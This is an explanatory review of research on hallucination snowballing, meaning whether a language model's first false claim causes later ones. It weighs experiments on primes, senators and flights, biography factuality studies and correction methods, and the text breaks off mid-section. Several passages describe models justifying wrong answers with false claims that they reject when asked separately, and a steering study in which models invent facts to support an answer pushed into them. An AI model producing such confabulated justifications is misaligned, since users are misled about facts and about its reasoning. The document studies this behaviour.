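# Does correcting a language model's first false claim prevent the errors that follow?

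## How a false claim can affect the text that follows it

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, presents as fact. Hallucinations often come in groups. For example, a model that gets someone's profession wrong may then list works the person never produced. When an earlier error leads to new ones like this, researchers call it hallucination snowballing. An obvious remedy is to catch the first false statement while the model is still writing, and either stop the text there or correct the statement. Whether that prevents the later errors depends on why they happen, which researchers disagree about.

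### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model generates them one at a time. A neural network takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the answer. Each new token therefore depends only on the prefix and the random draw.

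Once a model writes a false date, the date goes back into the network in the same form as a true one. A left-to-right model can only append text, so even if it writes "that was wrong" two sentences later, the false sentence stays in the prefix. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) contrasts these dominant models with newer diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds. In principle, diffusion models could go back and revise, but according to *Beyond Replacement* (2026), the standard versions never change a token once they have filled it in, and researchers have had to add the ability to replace, insert and delete tokens.

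There is an old reason to expect trouble from the left-to-right loop. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named it exposure bias. In training, the model learns to predict each word of an existing passage from the genuine words before it. In symbols, training makes the quantity

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, where every $w$ is a word of the reference text. When the model generates, its own earlier choices take the place of $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$. One bad choice therefore leaves it with a prefix unlike the ones it trained on, which makes another bad choice likelier, and Ranzato and colleagues expected the errors to accumulate quickly.

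They worked with recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, and later work did not settle how serious the problem is. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a transformer given long prefixes, some with the words shuffled, still produced fairly good text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors did accumulate and made the text worse. Training methods have also changed. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes its own answers and a "teacher" model grades them token by token, so the student practises on the kind of prefix it will meet in use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) both present this method as a way to counter exposure bias. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the same reason for using it, explaining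 that a student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes will drift further from its training examples unless it learns to recover.

In factual text, commitment probably matters more than exposure bias. Commitment is the tendency of later text to stay consistent with what is already there. A sentence that gives a real person the wrong profession is still ordinary English, and the training data contains thousands of sentences of the same form. The model continues it as such texts usually continue, by agreeing with it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) describes this for yes-or-no questions: once the model has written "Yes" or "No", that token stays in the context, and a coherent justification has to agree with it. Training a model on its own output may not remove this tendency, because good writing depends mostly on staying consistent.

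Neither mechanism explains where the first false claim comes from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cause is statistical. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model either has it from the training text or guesses. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the theory predicts that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its first stage of training. Later training tends to preserve the guessing, since most tests give no credit for "I don't know". The paper also argues that writing word by word doesn't cause these errors in models any more than it does in human speakers. If that is right, a new error can appear anywhere in a text, even if everything before it is true.

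### A biography with two kinds of error

Take an invented person. Edda Marlow was a mapmaker, born in Bristol in 1868, who lived in Lisbon for ten years, never married, and died in 1931. A model asked for her life writes:

> Edda Marlow was born in Bristol in 1868. She was a novelist who wrote *The Tin Harbour* and *Nine Letters to Agnes*. She lived in Lisbon for ten years, never married, and died in 1940.

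A claim is a single statement that a reader can check separately. This text has eight: the birthplace, the year of birth, the profession, each of the two novels, the connection to Lisbon, the marital status and the year of death. The profession is the first false claim, and three more follow it. All three are downstream errors, meaning false claims that come after the first, whatever their cause.

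The novels are dependent errors, because the model would not have credited Marlow with either of them if the prefix had said "mapmaker". If the model has no good information about when she died, and would have written 1940 for a mapmaker as well, then the year of death is an independent error, even though it comes later in the text and looks like a result of the first one.

Evidence supports four of the eight claims, which gives the text a factual precision of 50%. This form of the measure comes from *FACTSCORE*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke model-written biographies of 183 people into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58%. The measure covers only what the model wrote, so a model that writes less can score higher. Some claims counted as unsupported may also be true. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for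 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three.

Readers can only roughly separate errors that depend on an earlier one from errors that don't. Min and colleagues had annotators set aside facts that only expanded on an unsupported one. If a text falsely claimed that a performer had appeared in a programme, for example, annotators marked the statement that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant, whether or not it was true. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web and write up the results, links a later error to an earlier hallucination when the earlier one supports it or the later one derives from it. The study rightly calls this link a potential dependency, because the fact that two claims fit together doesn't show that one caused the other. A model with no information about Marlow might invent two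 novels after wrongly calling Marlow a novelist, but it might as readily have invented two atlases if it had correctly said mapmaker. An error can also depend on an earlier one without appearing to. If a real novelist called Marlow died in 1940, the model may have given the wrong year because it had the wrong profession, and no reader would see the connection.

### The causal question as a comparison

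The way around this is to compare two versions of the text. Keep everything up to the first false claim. In one version leave the claim as it is, in the other replace it with the correct one, let the model write on from each, and count the false claims after that point:

$$\text{effect of the first error} = N_{\text{kept}} - N_{\text{replaced}}$$

For Marlow, $N_{\text{kept}}$ is 3. If the repaired version describes a mapmaker's life correctly but still gives 1940 as the year she died, $N_{\text{replaced}}$ is 1 and the effect is 2. If it also lists two atlases that do not exist, $N_{\text{replaced}}$ is 3 and the effect is zero. The repair still removed both novels, which were dependent errors by the definition above, but two new errors replaced them. For anyone deciding whether to build a correction system, the net count is what matters.

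A single pair of texts is not enough to show the effect of a correction, because the sampler chooses words at random. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model says its favorite color is blue and adds that blue is the color of the sea. If the model is given the same answer cut off after "blue", it may finish quite differently even with no edit, so a new ending after "blue" is changed to "purple" is little evidence that the edit caused it. An experimenter can average over many continuations, which is the sensible way to read the two $N$s, or use the method Chatzi and colleagues built to hold the sampler's random choices fixed across both versions. The continuations should also be of similar length, or the experimenter should compare the share of false claims as well as the number, since a longer text has more room for errors.

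Much of the apparent evidence on this question shows only that errors tend to fall late in a text, without making the comparison. Min and colleagues found markedly worse precision in the later parts of biographies from all three systems they tested. They offered two explanations without choosing between them. Early errors may cause later ones, or biographies may open with the kinds of facts that the training text repeats most often, such as nationality and profession, and get to obscure ones later. Marlow's year of death, for example, comes at the end of her biography because biographies conventionally put it there.

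*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so that every item could be marked right or wrong without a judge. Where 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. The early errors may have caused the later ones, but a problem that is too hard for a model will also produce errors both early and late. Amit and colleagues also point out that the length of the answer so far and the number of errors in it naturally vary together. They then edited the earlier items directly, making correct items wrong and wrong ones right, and found that earlier errors and length each had a separate effect. The task in this experiment was translating DNA letters into their complements, chosen because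 the items hardly depend on one another, which makes it very different from writing a biography.

### Detectors, halting and repair

A detector is a program that marks claims as probably false, in this case while the model is still writing. The detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reads the network's internal activations at each token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its better version gave a fabricated item a higher score than a genuine one about 90% of the time. It still misses some false claims and flags some true ones, so the first claim it flags may not be the first false claim.

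Halting ends the answer at the flagged claim. This prevents all later errors, whatever their cause, but it also omits the true claims that would have followed. A reader of Marlow's biography would not see the mention of Lisbon or learn that she never married.

Repair replaces the flagged claim in the prefix and lets the model continue from there. It needs a source for the correct fact, such as a web search. It also has to start early enough in the text to include the original error. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that once a wrong entity is in the text, adjusting only the words after it may produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

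Halting at a flagged claim prevents both dependent and independent errors in the text that would follow. Repairing the claim corrects that error, but it can be relied on to prevent only the dependent errors that would follow, so the value of repair depends on the comparison above.

### Three views of what a correction can do

On one view, early errors cause later ones. The best-known evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified wrong answers with claims that they rejected when asked about them separately. If most later errors arise this way, answers should contain far fewer of them when the first false claim is corrected than when it is left in place.

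Others hold that later errors mostly have their own causes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) favor an explanation called facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and guesses more as the text gets longer. If so, correcting Marlow's profession would fix that claim but leave the rest of the text about as unreliable as before.

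A third position accepts that early errors do damage but holds that one correction is too little or comes too late. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) changed a small model's internal activations while leaving the text alone. A change at a single step turned a wrong answer into a right one in 12.5% of trials, compared with 33.3% when the change was held over four steps. These figures are rough because each condition had only 24 trials. The concern also applies to correcting text. Suppose the detector misses "novelist" and flags only *Nine Letters to Agnes*. Deleting that title leaves the wrong profession and the other novel in the prefix, and the model continues from there.

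## The case that a first false claim causes later ones

The idea of hallucination snowballing comes from experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The final version of their paper, from 2024, adds Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat. The error rates they measured can't be applied to current models, which are far stronger. Their argument remains more relevant than those rates because it concerns why a model makes a false claim that it could apparently have avoided.

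Zhang and colleagues' first example is a question about whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 answered "No" and gave as proof that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it isn't, so the false multiplication doesn't seem to come from missing knowledge. The researchers think GPT-4 made the false claim because it had already written "No", and a number that isn't prime must have factors.

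### Two conditions for snowballing

They expected this to happen when the answer comes before the reasoning and the problem is too long to solve in one step. People usually answer a yes-or-no question first and explain afterwards, and chat models have learned to do the same. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its answers, and GPT-3.5's in 98.40%. In the remaining answers, the models often committed to an answer within a few words.

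The limit on steps arises because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single step. These are roughly the problems that a computer can split into many small pieces and work on all at once. Tracing a route through a network is outside this class unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, and testing whether a number is prime is probably outside it too. A model that has to answer such a question in its first token will therefore sometimes get it wrong. However, the theorem applies only to inputs above a certain size, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that a five-digit number or a map of 14 cities is large enough.

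### The questions and the separate-session check

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- The prime questions use only prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always yes.
- The senator questions ask whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college. They use only pairs for which no such senator exists, so the answer is always no.
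- The flight questions list 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and ask whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The flights always form two separate networks, with the start in one and the destination in the other, so the answer is again always no.

The researchers used a single correct answer so that any wrong answer would need a specific piece of false evidence, such as a factor, a senator or a flight, which they could then check.

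On average, GPT-3.5 got 60% of the questions wrong, GPT-4 83% and LLaMA 67%. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer.

The researchers then asked the same model about the false evidence in each justification, in a new session without the original answer in the prefix. For example, after GPT-4 factored 9791 into 13 × 751, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751. For senator questions, they asked about the state and the college separately, and for flight questions, they supplied the whole list of flights again. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA 94%.

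Only claims that the model rejected in the new session counted as snowballed. GPT-4 once falsely claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and it repeated the claim in the new session. Zhang and colleagues left this error out because GPT-4 may just have had the fact wrong. The averages also combine very different rates. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors.

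### Reasoning first, and two other remedies

If the early answer is the problem, a model should do better when it reasons before answering. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question and ran the three sets again. Adding up their counts over all 1,500 questions gives these totals:

| Model | Wrong answers, original prompt | Of these, snowballed | Wrong answers, "step by step" | Of these, snowballed |
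|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 902 | 619 (69%) | 141 | 123 (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 | 1,086 (87%) | 58 | 55 (95%) |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 1,000 | 946 (95%) | 1,003 | 937 (93%) |

The new prompt reduced GPT-4's snowballed answers from 1,086 to 55, so it prevented most of the snowballing on these questions. The snowballed share of GPT-4's errors rose to 95%, as Zhang and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper, but GPT-4 made only 58 errors under the new prompt. LLaMA did not improve overall.

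The remaining errors could start inside the reasoning. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and then built its route on the one that didn't exist. Harder questions also brought back the old habit. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of the questions wrong despite the step-by-step prompt, and on inspection the models were again committing to answers early. (The paper's printed example of a question about three primes includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. If the test set contained similar slips, some of the "wrong" answers on primes were right.)

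The large improvement on the simpler questions fits the snowballing account, but it doesn't show that early commitment causes the later errors. The prompt to reason first delays the model's answer and also gives it many more tokens to work the answer out. This removes both conditions at once, and the extra computation might account for most of the gain.

Raising the temperature, which makes the sampler choose less likely tokens more often, barely helped. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 81.7% at the highest setting. The researchers also tried beam search, which develops several candidate texts and keeps those with the highest overall probability, so a text with a bad opening can in principle lose to one with a better opening. They could run it only on LLaMA, with ten candidates. Errors fell from 248 to 176 on primes and rose from 265 to 365 on senators, and the total stayed at exactly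 1,000. These results are weak evidence about commitment, since both methods can help only if the model already gives the right answer a fair probability.

### Would a model that always answers "No" pass the check?

Because every number in the prime set is prime, the correct answer to every follow-up question about a factor is "No". The study has no comparison set in which the factor is real, so a model that answered "No" to every question about divisibility would seem to recognize all of its errors.

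The published counts show that a general preference for "No" can't explain the results in some cases. GPT-3.5 failed to reject 214 of its 339 false factorizations, so it wasn't answering "No" automatically. Some of the senator checks have "Yes" as the correct answer, and GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire before denying that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. The flight questions give the best evidence, because the wrong first answer there was "Yes", and all three models then rejected more than 90% of the flights they had invented. A general preference for "No" can't explain both replies, although the models might still have leaned towards "No" on questions about single flights. A control with real flights would have shown whether they did.

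The doubt remains for GPT-4 and LLaMA on primes, and it is greater in a rerun from March 2024. There, GPT-3.5 wrongly said that 473 of the 500 numbers were not prime, then rejected 470 of its 473 factorizations. A model that always answered "No" would produce almost the same figures.

Question sets made up only of primes also make accuracy figures misleading. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March 2023 and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test, on 500 numbers that were not prime, which showed that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". In one typical answer, GPT-4 listed all the divisors it would have to try and then, without doing the divisions, asserted that none of them worked.

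This makes part of the step-by-step result less impressive. GPT-4's errors on primes fell from 374 to 37, but the model may only have switched from habitually guessing one answer to habitually guessing the other. The problem is smaller for snowballing itself, because Zhang and colleagues expected the first answer to be little better than a guess and were explaining what follows it.

### What rejecting a claim shows about its cause

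A model's ability to reject a claim doesn't by itself show why it made the claim. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Testing whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while finding the factors of an unfamiliar number can take dozens. A model might invent wrong factors because finding the right ones is hard, and still reject them afterwards.

A test of this would use numbers that aren't prime, such as 8633, which is 89 × 97. Suppose a model correctly answers that 8633 isn't prime, gives the wrong factors, and rejects them in a new session. The study's check would count those factors as snowballing, even though no false claim came before them. The prime set contains no such numbers, so the study can't measure how often this happens.

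Even so, the case for a causal link is strong on these particular questions. If GPT-4 had written that 9677 is prime, that answer would not have called for any factors. The false multiplication therefore depends on the first answer, as clearly as anyone could show without an experiment. Zhang and colleagues never tested this by changing the first answer and letting the model continue. Researchers have since run that kind of test by replacing the first wrong fact in a text.

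The link is so clear partly because of how the questions were designed. Once a model has denied that a prime number is prime, any factorization it gives will be false, and it can stay truthful only by contradicting itself or saying nothing more. Ordinary factual text is rarely so restrictive. A model that has wrongly called Edda Marlow a novelist can still correctly write that she lived in Lisbon. The experiments therefore show how much damage a first error can do when no true continuation fits it, but they can't show what share of the errors in a biography arises this way.

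### Whether the order of answer and reasoning is to blame

Some later work supports the idea that answering first is harmful. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) studied a trick question in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A prompt that made the model reason in a set structure stopped working once other instructions forced the model to state its conclusion first.

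But reasoning first doesn't reliably prevent the error, even on that question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked it 210 times of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025 that can either answer directly or think at length first. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Its error rate was between 85% and 100% under every prompt, with thinking on or off. Earlier runs had suggested that thinking helped, with error rates as low as 45%, but in 31 of them a length limit cut the model off before it answered. Jo's result covers one model and one question, and mainly shows that a model can reason at length and still miss the fact that matters.

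With images, a model can do better by giving its answer before its reasons. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks the correct statement about a picture. When the model answered first, its score on a measure where lower is better fell from 0.092 to 0.050. The designers wanted to keep the model's reasoning about a wrong option from influencing its choice. This is also a worry that the model will commit to an early error, but here the error is in the reasoning rather than the answer. Reasoning first may help mostly with problems that take several steps, as Zhang and colleagues' second condition implies, and do harm when the model could have recognized the answer at once.

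A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal activations of five small models just before they began to reason. From these they could usually predict the final answer well, though less well on logic problems, where reasoning also helped the models most. They then changed the activations to push the models towards wrong answers. Some models made up facts to support the new answer, and one stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the conclusion no longer followed from it.

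This is direct evidence that a leaning towards a wrong answer can produce false supporting claims. If the leaning is already there before the first word, a text edit such as changing "No" to "Yes" in the prefix might not remove it. The evidence calls for caution, however, because Cox and colleagues intervened at every token, including those of the final answer, and the method had little success on the one model they tested that had special training in reasoning.

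They also found that text alone can be enough to make a model answer wrongly. They took answers that the models had got right and inserted into the reasoning a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On a task of spotting anachronisms, each of the five models then changed its answer more than half the time, although the models hardly needed written reasoning to do this task correctly. If false text in the prefix can overturn an otherwise correct answer, correcting that text should at least sometimes help.

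### Evidence from later models

The March 2024 rerun appears to be the latest published use of the separate-session check. In that rerun, GPT-4 rejected 93% of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 rejected 91%. The GPT-3.5 figure is uncertain because the paper reports 371 wrong answers on senators in one place and 471 in another.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, reused the three question sets on 14 models, the newest from 2024. Their prompts told the model to answer yes or no first. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of the questions and Llama-3-70B on 87%, while RedPajama-3B, a much weaker model, was wrong on only 39%. That ranking seems to reflect the models' habitual guesses more than their ability. They didn't ask the models about their supporting claims separately, so they reproduced the wrong first answers but not the evidence for snowballing.

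The most relevant work on recent models takes a different approach. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama families write long factual answers, without thinking first, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. The study compares the risk of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one with the risk after a supported one:

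$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim unsupported})}{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim supported})}$$

If errors fell at random, a model's rate of unsupported claims would be the same after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio of the two rates would be 1. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but its rate was about 50% after an unsupported claim and about 29% after a supported one. The smallest model's rate after a supported claim was 74%.

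These figures show that errors cluster, and more so in larger models, but not that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti kept only answers with both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of hard topics, but a model that has no information about Marlow's travels will still probably get two neighboring sentences about them wrong.

Chakrabarti also ran an intervention, which uses a stronger model, the "oracle", for comparison. For each possible next token $x$, it measures how far the two models disagree:

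$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

Wherever the disagreement was large after the first unsupported claim, the method lowered the probability of tokens whose $\delta$ was far from the average, without changing the average. In six models from the three families, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%.

Chakrabarti takes this as proof that errors perpetuate themselves through the way a model chooses its words. The result is less direct evidence about the effect of a first false claim, because the method left that claim in the text and changed how the model wrote what came after it. The method also used a stronger model's probabilities throughout, so it could have prevented both errors that depended on the first claim and errors that didn't. If anything, the result suggests that many later errors are avoidable even when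 the first is left uncorrected. Chakrabarti describes the figures as an upper limit, since a practical system would not have the oracle.

Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a method of detecting errors that has a model produce several versions of a claim and measures how much they differ in meaning. Its scores were about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run, which means that the models varied less when continuing an error than when starting one. The follow-on claims were also almost four times as common as the first ones. A detector that uses this method is therefore less likely to catch a follow-on error than the first error in a run.

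## The case that later errors would have come anyway

Errors may cluster in a text only because the model knows little about the subject. If so, most later errors do not depend on the first, and correcting it would leave most of them in place.

This view starts from a pattern that several groups have found, in which models tend to state correct facts before incorrect ones. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) devised a score for how cleanly a text divides in this order, and they found the pattern in biographies written by models. Min and colleagues had left open whether early errors or the order of the facts produces it. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations, and their study is the best evidence that later errors mostly have causes other than the earlier ones.

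### Longer biographies are less accurate

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote biographies of the 183 people that Min and colleagues had used, at requested lengths of 100 to 500 words. A program split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any fact that Wikipedia didn't support. On a sample of 786 facts, the program's verdicts matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

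Factual precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In a second task, which involved describing 140 subjects such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% in the shortest texts to 96.9% in the longest.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for later errors. Early errors might lead to later ones (error propagation). A long prefix might make a model less accurate even if everything in it is true. Or the model might be running out of reliable knowledge (facts exhaustion). Correcting an early error would affect later ones only through error propagation.

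### Do false facts follow one another?

They looked for error propagation first with autocorrelation, a statistic that shows whether values a certain distance apart in a series tend to be alike. They turned each biography into a series $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with 1 for a false fact and 0 for a supported one. For facts $k$ places apart, the coefficient is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-k} d_i \, d_{i+k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

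where $\bar{x}$ is the share of false facts in that biography and $d_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ is how far each value lies from it. A positive coefficient means that false facts tend to fall $k$ places from other false facts.

The eight claims in Marlow's biography give the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Half of them are false, so $\bar{x}$ is ½, and every value lies ½ above or below it. Of the seven pairs of neighboring claims, four match and each add ¼ to the numerator, while the three that differ each subtract ¼. The numerator is therefore ¼, the denominator is 8 × ¼ = 2, and $r_1$ is 0.125. Among claims two places apart, only one pair in six matches, so $r_2$ is −0.5. Values from such a short series are erratic, which is why Zhao and colleagues averaged the coefficients over all the biographies.

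For GPT-4o, the coefficient for adjacent facts, $r_1$, was about 0.1, and the coefficients for facts two to eight places apart were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The results for GPT-3.5 were about the same. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an $r_1$ of 0.18 and also showed no detectable correlation between facts further apart.

Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but a coefficient of 0.1 can mean that an error is more than twice as likely after a false fact as after a true one. In a long series, $r_1$ is roughly the error rate after a false fact minus the error rate after a true one. If 9% of all facts are false, an $r_1$ of 0.1 means that about 18% are false after a false fact and about 8% after a true one. The rates that Chakrabarti found for Qwen3-8B, 50% and 29%, differ by 0.21, which is close to the coefficient for Llama, so the two studies draw opposite conclusions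 from similar amounts of clustering.

The better argument for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion is that the association fades quickly. If all of it is causal and each error affects only the next fact, one error leads to 0.1 further errors directly, 0.01 at the next step and so on, for a total of about 0.11. An editor would then have to correct about nine errors to prevent one later error. With Chakrabarti's difference of 0.21, the editor would have to correct about four.

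That estimate could be too low, because the formula subtracts each biography's own average and so can miss an error's lasting effects. If a wrong profession made a third of all later claims false, scattered evenly through the text, it would raise the average and leave the coefficient near zero. The automatic checker also disagreed with the annotators on 11% of the sampled facts, while only about 9% of GPT-4o's facts counted as false, so a good part of those "errors" may be the checker's own. Random mistakes of this kind would hide some of the real association.

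### Planting an error in the first sentence

Correlation can't show what an early error causes, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took the first sentence of each biography, had GPT-4o make it false, and let the model continue from both versions. For example, "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" became a sentence with the date July 14, 1943. Factual precision came out as follows:

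| | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered first sentence | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The second sentence was half a percentage point less accurate after an altered opening, but the later text as a whole was slightly more accurate. The later text was also a little shorter, averaging 58.6 facts against 60.4 after the original opening. That works out to about 5.2 false facts after the altered opening and 5.6 after the original, so by this count the planted errors did not increase the number of later errors.

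The changes were small, however. After Zhao and colleagues ran the altering prompt three times, 83% of the facts in the altered sentences were still true. The alteration raised the share of false facts by about 14 percentage points. If each false fact raised the next fact's risk of being false by 10 percentage points, as the autocorrelation suggests, precision would fall by only about 1.4 points right after the first sentence and by less over the whole second sentence, which is compatible with the measured drop of 0.5 points. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the experiment is good evidence against large effects from such errors but not against small ones.

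The choice of facts to change matters more. A model can get Harrison Ford's birthday wrong and still list the right films, because little else in a biography depends on the day an actor was born. A wrong birth year matters somewhat more, since a model may work out ages from it, but most of the biography can stay the same. If the model calls a mapmaker a novelist, however, the rest of the career has to change or the text will contradict itself.

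GPT-4o also usually had the right fact available, as the 97% precision of its own first sentences shows. One altered biography began by placing the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. The next sentence put his show on a Cleveland station, and the last called him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. The model had returned to what it learned in training. A model that makes an error of its own often lacks the correct fact. If it has never seen Marlow's profession, it has no reason to switch to mapmaking in the second sentence.

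Zhao and colleagues think later precision may have risen slightly because of changes like one in the same biography. The version with Cincinnati left out Trivisonno's date of birth, which was wrong in the original.

So the experiment shows that incidental errors don't spread through a biography when they are planted where the model would otherwise be correct. It doesn't show this for errors that other claims depend on. Zhang and colleagues had found many dependent errors in questions where a wrong answer could not be followed by a true justification. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing a model's own first error on an obscure subject halved the errors that followed, whether or not the replacement was true. Early errors should also matter more in research agents, which build each step on earlier ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* traced chains of errors in such systems'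 work and found that, in Google's and OpenAI's, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the early stage.

### Long context and facts exhaustion

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a long prefix harms accuracy by having GPT-4o write two sections about a person in one answer. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words. The researchers scored only the second, which covered the person's career in 200 words. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose from 92.49% at about 150 words to 92.79% at about 450.

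This result is also evidence against error propagation, though Zhao and colleagues don't use it that way. A longer first section almost certainly contained more false claims, yet the career section that followed was no less accurate. Getting someone's school or hometown wrong apparently causes few additional errors in an account of their career.

The test for facts exhaustion compared answers about one topic with answers about two. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote 200 words on each in one answer, then did so again with the topics in the opposite order. When the answers were pooled, each condition had 400 words on each topic.

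Answers that covered two topics were more accurate than answers of the same length that covered one, so length alone does not explain the difference. For one pair of topics, precision was 88.27% with two topics per answer and 86.02% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% with two and 82.49% with one. Across all three pairs, the difference was between 2.25 and 2.86 percentage points. The two-topic answers contain only the first 200 words on each topic, while the single-topic answers also contain the second 200. This implies that the second 200 words were about 5 points less accurate than the first.

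Facts exhaustion predicts this, but so does a narrower form of error propagation in which errors spread within a topic but not into the next one. A false claim at the start of an early-life section could affect nearly 400 words in one condition and fewer than 200 in the other. The autocorrelation result makes this narrower propagation less likely, because it found no association beyond the next fact, but the topic experiment can't exclude it. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals to determine which facts it had learned. They inferred from the accuracy of its answers that it was running out of reliable facts.

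One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. In the 100-word version, it had dated the start of his term to February 2010. The model could evidently produce a better date, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error in the longer text.

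Facts exhaustion still seems the most likely main cause of the decline in these biographies. The other explanations predict effects that Zhao and colleagues looked for and mostly didn't find. But the experiments with planted errors, long prefixes and paired topics all used the same model and the same kind of text. Biographies fit the facts exhaustion explanation unusually well because they are largely lists of facts that don't follow from one another.

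### Would the model make the same error if asked separately?

If later errors have their own causes, a model should often make them even when it has written nothing beforehand. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) provide a way to check this. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics and asked them of 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered all five questions on a topic in one long reply, and also answered each question separately.

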